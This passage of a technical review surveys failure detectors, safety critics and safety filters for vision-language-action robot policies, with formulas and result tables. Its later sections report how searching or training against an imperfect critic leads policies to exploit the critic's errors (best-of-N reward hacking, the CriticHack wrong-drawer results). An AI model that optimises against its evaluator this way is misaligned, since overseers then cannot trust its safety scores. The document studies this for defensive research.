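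If a robot model's hidden states can be used to predict failure, they contain information that correlates with it. But the policy might not use that information, and the correlation might be unrelated to the mistake that caused the failure.

### How SAFE works

Researchers usually compare their failure detectors for VLAs with *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025). SAFE takes feature vectors from the policy's final layer, just before the model converts them into an action. A VLA produces several of these vectors for each decision, so SAFE combines them into one, for instance by averaging.

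They built two detectors. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately with a small network $g$ and adds up the scores so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big) \qquad\qquad L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Each step adds at most 1, so $s_t$ cannot exceed $t$. Minimising the loss $L$ pushes $s_t$ towards $t$ in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones.

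SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It outputs a single score between 0 and 1 at each step and trains with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t \Big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \Big]$$

Both detectors need only one label per run, which makes the training data easy to prepare, but every step of a failed run then counts as failing. If the gripper drops the milk at step 60, training still pushes up the scores for the first 59 steps. As a result, anything that tends to accompany failure, such as a difficult task, can raise the score.

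Gu and colleagues wanted a detector that also works on tasks absent from its training data. They held out three of the ten long tasks in LIBERO-10, which has 50 runs per task. They also held out one of the four tasks for each of the two real robots simulated in SimplerEnv.

### Where SAFE won and where it didn't

The main measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. On the 0-to-100 scale that Gu and colleagues use, guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector 100. These are results on unseen tasks:

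| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Variation in gripper commands | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces its actions as a sequence of tokens. The nearest-neighbour method stores the features from all training runs, without training a network, and checks whether new features lie closer to those from the failures or the successes. The gripper method draws ten actions from the policy and measures how much their gripper commands differ.

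Other methods beat SAFE in some tests. The gripper method did best with π0 on LIBERO, and STAC, which compares successive action chunks, did best with π0-FAST, scoring 85.3. Both methods need several action samples at each step, which slows down a large policy, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

SAFE-MLP's 4-point lead over nearest neighbours comes mostly from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO columns, SAFE-MLP averages 75.7 and nearest neighbours 74.8. On seen tasks the two methods scored almost the same, at 81.4 and 81.3, so the features seem to matter more than the network applied to them.

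The physical test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. SAFE-MLP scored 86.8 on seen tasks but only 64.2 on unseen ones. The best other method scored 80.4 and 60.3. Gu and colleagues suggest the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common. In some simulations, by contrast, hidden states from failures in different tasks clustered in the same region.

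### A threshold that limits false alarms

The robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total that can only grow, so a value of 5 might be unusually high at step 10 but normal at step 40. Gu and colleagues therefore use *functional conformal prediction*, which sets a different threshold for each step.

Researchers set the threshold by running the detector on successful runs that it didn't train on. The threshold at each step is the average score plus an allowance, which is larger where scores normally vary more. They scale the allowance so that a chosen share of these runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. With 19 successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, 18 must stay below it.

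If new runs resemble the old ones, the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run is then at most 10%. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so even a detector that always outputs zero would satisfy it.

New tasks also weaken the guarantee, because they may not resemble the old ones. Gu and colleagues set the thresholds on seen tasks and tested them on unseen ones. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

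Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, test many alarm thresholds and keep only those that, with 90% confidence, hold false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none.

It refused to certify 4 to 7 of the 14 trained detectors, depending on the limits. On seen tasks, both limits held for every detector it certified. On unseen tasks, the false alarm limit held for 40 to 86% of the certified detectors, compared with at most 21% of detectors with ordinary conformal thresholds. When it refuses, the user learns before deployment that the detector is too weak for the job.

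### Is the detector just counting steps?

LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues until time runs out. If SAFE-MLP gave every decision a score of 0.1, whatever the robot did, a success after 13 decisions would total 1.3 and a failure after 28 would total 2.8. The detector would appear to separate successes from failures very well, even though its totals depended only on the length of the run.

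Those two lengths are medians from *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) for one set of LIBERO tasks. On those tasks, the number of decisions alone separated failures from successes perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 100. When the comparison included only the first five decisions of each run, four failure detectors scored between 44 and 63.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with a "detector" that only counts steps, using 816 episodes from a frozen GR00T N1.7 policy. When all episodes had the same length, the detector's balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. When successful episodes stopped early, it rose to 96.5%.

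Gu and colleagues controlled for this problem in their LIBERO comparison by cutting every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task, so elapsed time could not separate runs within a task. Their SimplerEnv and real-robot runs already had a fixed length for each task. Elapsed time therefore can't explain most of SAFE's results, even though SAFE-MLP adds up its scores over time.

A different shortcut remains. Some tasks are harder than others, so a detector can score well by recognising the task. Li and colleagues checked this on the ten-task LIBERO data that Gu and colleagues released. After the cut, the clock scored only 58.7 across all tasks. A predictor that used nothing but each task's failure rate in other runs scored 84.3. (They did not rerun SAFE's learned detectors, so how much these rely on the shortcut is unknown.)

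The hidden states may indicate that a task is hard even when the detector has no data on how often that task fails. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Little can have gone wrong by then, so the detector was probably responding to the task or the starting scene. Such a warning could be useful before a robot starts work, but it doesn't identify a dangerous movement.

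The real-robot test largely avoids both shortcuts because every task had a fixed length and equal numbers of successes and failures. SAFE's score of 64.2 on the unseen tasks in this test is therefore the best available estimate of how well it distinguishes successful runs from failed ones on a new task.

### Does the warning come before the failure?

ROC-AUC gives full credit for an alarm raised after the robot has failed, so Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms raised no later than the failure. They used Gemini, a vision-language model, to mark when each failure occurred in the videos.

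They also built their own probe, VLA-TuG. From each failed run, it trains only on the steps before the failure. They reason that later steps teach a detector to recognize runs that have already failed, rather than runs that are about to fail. This may be why, in SafeLoop's tests, SAFE's alarms often came only after the object had fallen.

The table shows scores on unseen tasks. Each score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of a run would score 20.

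| What was new | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, in simulation | 42.3 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Combination of familiar elements, in simulation | 46.2 | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| Skill, in simulation | 23.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Task, on a real robot | 20.2 | 25.1 | 25.8 |

On seen tasks in simulation, the three detectors scored between 54 and 68. Training on the steps before failure helped most when the whole skill was new. But on the real robot, even VLA-TuG did little better than random alarms on an unseen task.

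*FailureSpot* (2026) also addresses timing. It trains on labels for individual steps, and labels only a small share of the steps to reduce the work. It had the best step-by-step accuracy on three VLAs in its own tests, but when Podolinsky and colleagues retested it, it scored only 20 to 26 on the three simulated settings above.

A warning can also come before the visible failure but too late to prevent it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured warning time against a *point of no return*. They saved the simulator's state at intervals, restarted the policy several times from each saved state and recorded how often it succeeded. The point of no return is the first saved state at which the success rate drops to 10% or less and stays there for all later ones.

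They tested a probe on OpenVLA, which completed 51.6% of 500 LIBERO runs. Considering only the period before the point of no return, its ROC-AUC was 71, with a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 79. What this means in practice depends on the threshold:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
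| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

With the strictest threshold, the detector missed the chance to prevent two thirds of the failures and still interrupted one in seven successful runs. Some of its performance may come from recognising the task. The test runs used the same ten tasks as the training runs, and OpenVLA completed one task in 80% of attempts and another in 12%.

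### Giving the features names

SAFE's alarms come with no explanation. Rogers and colleagues tried to find one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the numbers in the original hidden state. The dictionary in this study had 2,048 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once.

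Predictions from these features were about as accurate as those from the original hidden states, scoring 81 over all test steps compared with 80 for the hidden states. Some features were closely associated with success or failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, typically with the gripper almost motionless beside an object it should have picked up. Feature 1578 was active when the arm carried an object to a basket, and 28 of the 30 runs in which it was most active succeeded.

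Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when a feature became active. Across 12 feature-task pairs, these descriptions predicted the feature's activity in new clips with a ROC-AUC of 76, compared with 58 for shuffled descriptions. But the descriptions only capture correlations, and a stationary gripper, for example, may be a symptom of a mistake made much earlier.

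Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also tested whether such features influence the policy's actions. They held one feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 OpenVLA features linked to a direction of motion, the arm then moved in that direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% normally.

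Their detector, MIND, uses only features whose names also fit new runs. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the "about to close" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature is not, MIND reports that the policy commanded the gripper to close too early. With π0.5, the named features scored 99.1, against 98.8 for the full hidden state, and produced half as many false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues do not propose a recovery method, but such a diagnosis could help a robot choose between recovery policies.

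### Detecting failures without having seen any

SAFE needs failed runs for training, and collecting them on a real robot means letting it fail. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two warning signs that need no examples of failure.

The first is an unusual hidden state. They record the final-layer features for the data on which the policy was fine-tuned, then measure how far a new feature vector $f$ lies from the average $\mu$:

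$$d^2 = (f - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary. If two features vary independently, one usually by 1 and the other by 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if it is in the first feature and 0.25 if it is in the second. VLA-FAIL calculates a separate distance for each future action in the chunk and uses the largest.

π0.5 generates its actions from random noise, which also affects the hidden states. Seligmann and colleagues therefore always use the same noise sample for this measurement, so that only the robot's observation can change the score.

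The second warning sign is disagreement between overlapping action chunks. Suppose that, for the same moment, one chunk would put the gripper 10 centimetres into the fridge and the next would put it at 14. VLA-FAIL divides the 4-centimetre difference by the range of the planned movement, which gives 2 for a 2-centimetre movement but only 0.1 for a 40-centimetre one. It then smooths the result over time, because a policy may change its plan once for a good reason.

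An alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold, which is set by conformal prediction on successful runs. The check adds only 1 to 2% to the time the policy takes.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs for each model-task pair. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are right. They conclude that only the combination of both signs is reliable across tasks. On a drawer task with X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter model, the combination scored 0.91, compared with 0.83 for chunk disagreement alone.

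Averaged over all 12 combinations of policy and task, however, chunk disagreement alone scored 0.89, feature distance alone 0.82, and the two combined 0.86. Results in simulation were similar. There, the hidden states mainly helped detect failures sooner. Adding them to chunk disagreement improved a combined measure of precision and detection time from 0.27 to 0.18 (lower is better) with X-VLA, but made practically no difference with π0.5.

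VLA-FAIL can miss a failure in which both the features and the actions look normal, such as when a robot moves smoothly but doesn't follow its instruction. It also needs the fine-tuning data, and it can't check chunk disagreement if the robot carries out every chunk to the end.

### Unfamiliar doesn't mean failing

A VLA often succeeds with objects and rooms that were not in its training data. A blue milk carton may be new to the policy but no harder to lift than a white one. A policy can also fail in a scene it has encountered many times. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that unfamiliar input alone is not a reliable sign of failure.

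SAFE's tests support this. Gu and colleagues adapted two detectors that measure how unusual the hidden states are, and even gave them failed runs to learn from. On unseen tasks, the detectors averaged 66.0 and 71.0, below both versions of SAFE. In the *EgoOddball* tests, Li and colleagues started with a predictor that used the robot's movements and added a measure of how unusual the camera image was. This improved the predictor's ROC-AUC by just 0.35 points over 1,248 simulated runs.

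Römer and colleagues measure uncertainty about the *action* instead. Many VLAs produce actions by *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and gradually moves them towards a usable action. At each stage, a network outputs the direction and speed of the change, called a velocity. The researchers use a small ensemble of such networks and measure how much their velocities differ. For two networks with velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$, the difference between the resulting distributions of actions is

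$$D = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u^1_s - u^2_s \big\rVert^2\, ds$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action). Disagreement near the end counts for more.

Measuring disagreement among several networks helps distinguish a robot that has more than one good option from one that hasn't learned what to do. These situations can look the same in actions sampled from a single network. If the robot can go around a jar on either side, a good policy may choose left half the time and right half the time, so the samples vary widely even though the networks agree on that split. If the training data never showed what to do, the networks are likely to give different answers. In Römer and colleagues' tests, this measure detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods, but it requires training and running several networks.

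### Using attention to correct the action

KNOWS, a filter introduced in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the policy's internal signals to correct its actions, whereas the detectors above can only raise an alarm. It applies the same kind of geometric rule as AEGIS, but AEGIS's way of identifying the obstacle is too slow to repeat at every step. KNOWS instead identifies the obstacle from the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a calculation.

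Park and colleagues recorded the weights of every attention head in the VLA π0.5 during four simulated runs and found a few heads that concentrate on the object the robot is about to approach. They chose the best one, head 3 in layer 12. At every step, KNOWS adds up this head's attention to each object over recent frames and adjusts for the object's size. It treats the object with the most attention as the target and all others as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it treats them all as obstacles.

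The researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that gets the correct obstacle and its exact position at the start but never updates them. The table averages their results over four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks:

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles near the target | Safe successes, still obstacles near the target | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe successes, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
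| None | 88% | 12% | 76% | 21% |
| Fixed at the start | 18% | 63% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 24% | 60% | 27% | 56% |

KNOWS performed nearly as well as a filter with perfect information when the obstacles were still. With moving obstacles, it more than doubled the share of runs that succeeded without a collision. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but tracking the objects and solving for the corrected action bring the total to 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 available for each step at 20 steps per second.

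The policy's attention indicates which object it is heading for, which may not be the one the user asked for. If the policy reaches for the jar instead of the milk, KNOWS will treat the jar as the target and stop protecting it. Like AEGIS, the filter covers only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

### From failure detector to safety critic

SAFE could not replace the safety critic in Recovery RL, even if its predictions were perfect, because it scores the current run and not a particular action. If SAFE gives a high score as the arm enters the fridge, that is a reason to stop the robot, but the score can't be used to choose between moving left, backing out and opening the gripper.

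The hidden states depend partly on the action the policy is producing, so a second sampled action might get a different score. But SAFE's training never compares two actions from the same situation, so the action with the lower score may not be the safer one.

Its labels also mark task failure rather than harm, so a run that delivers the milk but breaks the jar counts as a success. Training then lowers the scores for every step in that run, including the step where the jar broke.

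Turning a failure detector into a safety critic therefore requires labels for violations, an action as an additional input, and data on what different actions lead to. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, show how to collect such data in simulation. They save the complete state of the robot, policy and simulator at regular points, then restart from the same point with different responses. For each state $s$ and response $a$, they estimate

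$$Q^{\text{succ}}(s,a) = \Pr\left(\text{success in the remaining time} \mid s, a, \pi\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that takes over again after the response. They compared letting the policy continue with a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm pauses, opens the gripper if necessary and draws back.

Of 66 failed runs of the OpenVLA-OFT policy, 14 had at least one saved point from which simply continuing had an estimated success rate of 50% or more. When the recovery routine was also available, the number rose to 34. In some other conditions, the routine made success less likely. Whether a run can recover from a given state therefore depends on the response, which a single score for the run can't show.

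Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues still measure task success. Replacing "success" with "violation" in their formula gives the undiscounted quantity that a safety critic estimates. A network could learn this quantity from the same kind of restarts, with the policy's hidden states as input. Tabbara and colleagues' reachability critic already takes features from π0.5 as input.

However, this method needs many restarts, which are possible only in a simulator. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues needed 128,340 of them for 1,562 original runs. A critic trained on real runs has to learn from the one action the robot took in each situation and estimate the results of other actions by generalising from similar situations.

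## What happens when the critic is wrong?

A critic that generalises from similar situations will sometimes be wrong. It may give a low risk score to an action that leads to a violation, which is a *missed hazard*, or a high score to a harmless action, which causes a *false alarm*. Moving the risk threshold only trades one error for the other. What each error costs depends on how the robot uses the score:

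| Use of the critic | Missed hazard | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The robot carries out the dangerous action | The robot picks another action, or stalls if none passes |
| Handover | The task policy stays in control | The recovery policy interrupts a run that was going well |
| Training | The policy learns the dangerous action | The policy learns to avoid a useful action |

A critic's error has a longer effect if it occurs during training than if it occurs at run time. If the critic fails to flag a reach that hits a jar at run time, one jar breaks, and the next attempt may start from a slightly different position that the critic judges correctly. But a policy that learned to reach past the jar at a bad angle, because the critic scored that angle as safe during training, will keep doing so even after its developers have discarded the critic.

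False alarms also do more lasting harm in training. In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi switch off the task reward wherever the critic predicts danger, so a false alarm removes the robot's only reward for making progress. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that competing methods were often too cautious, lowering their cost by staying in safe places and never finishing the task.

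### When hazards are rare

Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes are hazardous, and a critic catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones. It gives 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false. If better training then cuts the hazardous episodes to 5 in 1,000, the same critic gives 4 or 5 true alarms and nearly 100 false ones, so a much larger share of its alarms are false.

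Checking at every step adds to the problem. With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe 500-step episode is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

if the steps are independent. Keeping this below 5% would require a rate of about 0.01% per step. In practice, neighbouring steps look alike, so false alarms tend to come in clusters and interrupt fewer episodes than the formula predicts. A critic that checks once per 16-step chunk would interrupt only about 3% of safe episodes at the original rate, but it might notice a hazard later.

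Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robot does after each one. A needless retreat took about 1.4 seconds in Shan and colleagues' tests. If cleaning up spilled milk takes ten minutes, retreating saves time on average when the chance of a spill it would prevent is above about 1 in 430. A robot that stops and waits for a person needs a far more selective critic.

### Why searching for a safe action finds the critic's mistakes

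The error rates above assume that the robot chooses actions without regard to the critic's scores. This assumption fails if the robot searches for actions that the critic scores as low-risk.

Suppose the forearm is wedged beside the jar and every available action has a true risk of 0.3. The threshold is 0.1, and the critic's scores are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single action then passes by mistake 2.3% of the time. If the robot draws five candidates, at least one passes 11% of the time. If it draws 100, the figure is 90%. (This assumes independent errors. A network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, which weakens the effect.)

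Training has the same bias, because it also favours actions with low estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, express it as an inequality. If each estimate contains an error $\epsilon_a$ that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\big(Q(a) + \epsilon_a\big)\right] \le \min_a Q(a)$$

The lowest estimate is on average no higher than the lowest true cost, and usually lower. The Bellman equation then passes this error back to earlier steps. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard constrained methods with the actual costs over 1,000 episodes and found the estimates consistently too low during training. The conservative critics described earlier are designed to overestimate risk to offset this.

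In some methods, the critic's error also affects the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the cost limit is 2.3, the true cost is 2.5 and the critic estimates 2.1. The multiplier should rise, but it falls. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward critic can be very inaccurate and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit. Methods that adjust the multiplier from recorded costs avoid this problem.

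Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of searching with a frozen policy. On 60 simulated tasks, the policy, π0.5, proposed up to 75 action chunks at each decision. A verifier predicted the result of each chunk and picked the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The verifier was a copy of the simulator with known errors added. In one version, the predicted object positions were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the second, the arm responded too strongly, and in the third, too weakly.

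| Selection | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, verifiers with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The errors removed most of the safety benefit. The search was harmful on some tasks, though not on average. With an arm model that responded too strongly, violations in the hardest tasks near human hands rose from 10% to 18% as the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75.

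A stricter rule didn't solve this. Khattar and colleagues discarded every proposal with a predicted violation and chose the best of the rest. With noisy object positions, unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals increased from five to 75, and in every case the verifier had missed the hazard. Part of the increase may come from decisions in which none of the first five proposals passed but a later one did, as in the jar example above. Choosing at random among the high-scoring proposals, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations somewhat, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

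### Training against a critic that looks accurate

Training puts much more optimization pressure on a critic than choosing among 75 proposals does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CriticHack*, using critics that score task success from images. These are reward critics, but the mechanism also applies to a safety critic used in training.

A robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training against a critic called Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical arm, training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

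The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, since success was rising and Robometer looked accurate. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, close to guessing.

They explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new frequency of an outcome $x$ is

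$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the critic's score and a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Suppose 60% of attempts achieve nothing and score 0.1, 20% succeed and score 0.8, and 20% open the wrong drawer and score 0.75. With $\beta = 0.5$, training changes these shares to 28%, 38% and 34%. The critic ranks success highest, yet wrong-drawer failures still become much more common, because they score well above the attempts they replace.

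Training can also make a hazard more common if the safety critic misses it. If knocking over a jar scores almost as well as a clean reach, and both score better than getting stuck, training will increase both. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how safe a critic is to train against. Developers also need to know its accuracy on violations that look like good behaviour. With a poor enough critic, the policy fails to learn even the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's judgements earned more and more predicted reward but never completed its task.

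### A world model that imagines a way out

World models can also cause missed hazards. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car and a forbidden area that never appears in the training data. The world model predicts that a car driving into the area will jump to a safe position outside it. A latent safety filter trained on such predictions learns that driving in is safe.

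Checking whether the predicted scene looks familiar doesn't help, because the imagined safe position looks entirely normal. Seo and colleagues instead measure how uncertain the *step* into that scene is. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a probability distribution $p_k$, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

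where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random. If each network predicts a narrow range in a different place, the combined distribution is much wider than any single one and $u$ is large. That disagreement indicates a lack of training data.

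The method, UNISafe, then treats uncertain steps as failures by changing the safety margin $\ell$:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin becomes negative when $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, and the safety equation propagates the negative value back to the actions that lead there. Conformal prediction calibrates $\epsilon$ on familiar runs, so it limits only how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar.

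The filter's performance depends heavily on the threshold $\epsilon$. In a simulated car test, the calibrated filter flagged 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it flagged to 43%.

Seo and colleagues next tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. They compared it with the latent safety filter described earlier, which ignores uncertainty:

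| Task policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Trained by imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation policy, the filter that ignored uncertainty did worse than no filter. UNISafe cut failures by about two thirds, but most of the runs it saved from failure ended without finishing the task. It also intervened much more often. With the first policy, it replaced about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the older filter.

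General pessimism did not work as well as measuring uncertainty. With the first policy, the failure rates were 33% and 41% for two filters trained with conservative losses but no uncertainty estimate.

A physical robot arm replayed 50 recorded attempts at the block game Jenga, all of which had brought down the tower. The tower fell again in 82% of replays with the older filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

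More data reduces UNISafe's advantage over the older filter. In another car test, with no unsafe runs in the training data, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 84% and the older filter's was 50%. Adding 1,000 random runs raised both to 97%. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations, where the networks may all make the same mistake. They suggest halting the robot if even the safety policy's action is too uncertain.

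### When the encoder leaves out the obstacle

A filter can also raise false alarms because its input lacks necessary detail. A world model's encoder may leave an obstacle out of the latent state if the obstacle contributes little to the training objective. If scenes with and without the obstacle have the same latent state, the filter can't distinguish them. A filter set to reject an action that would hit the obstacle will then also reject that action when the path is clear.

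Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a way to measure this. They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 hazards fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
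|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to block both B and C to catch every hazard, so it also blocks 40 safe actions. The proof is essentially that no such filter can catch every hazard while blocking fewer safe actions.

The experiment compared three safety filter designs in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. A randomly placed block was visible only in the camera images. The first design put a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. The second added the safety labels to the world model's training. The third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels. Conformal prediction calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards as safe.

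| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best by a wide margin, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. Adding labels to the world model's training hardly helped. The refusal rates are lower than the overlaps because the trained classifiers can make different decisions within a cell.

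The fourth column shows a weakness of conformal guarantees. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but most hazards were walls, which a filter can avoid using the ball's position alone. The first filter met its target even though it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. To confirm that the first filter could not detect the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter told the two scenes apart in none of the pairs, the second in 10% and the third in 86%.

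The separate encoder's one disadvantage was that 6% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two designs and 37% without a filter. The other two designs stopped the ball short of its goal in more than 60% of episodes, which probably prevented some contacts. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the overlap depends on cell size.

### When the safety signal measures something else

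Better encoders and uncertainty estimates can't correct wrong labels. If a person marks a ten-step clip as unsafe because of one bad step, the critic may learn to rate the other nine as unsafe too. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) found that costs learned from such clips tend to be too high, which can make the policy overly cautious.

Vision-language models offer a cheaper source of labels and might recognise danger before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* with CLIP, a frozen model that scores how well an image matches a caption. A simulated car received extra reward for similarity to captions about safe driving, weighted by a confidence score. Similarity to captions about danger, averaged over many episodes, fed into the Lagrange multiplier. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than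 four times the limit.

| Driving task | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes with CLIP added |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement on the hard setting is statistically detectable over ten training runs per method, but its size is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8 points. Some of the gain may come from inactivity, since 29% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% without it.

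The multiplier contributed practically nothing. Averaging the danger score over many episodes erases any information about when the score rose, and removing the added term would have changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004 in any run.

Tetteh and Fleming looked for early warnings on a simulated racetrack. None of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and even the danger score tended to fall. However, a score that reliably falls before a crash could still serve as a warning.

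Their follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), examines what makes the confidence score fall. The score is computed from the gap between an image's similarity to four safe captions and its similarity to four danger captions. The policies driving the car never received it, so it could not influence the crashes. Over 180 episodes with 130 separate collisions, the score dropped about 20 steps before contact, even compared with moments when obstacles were equally close.

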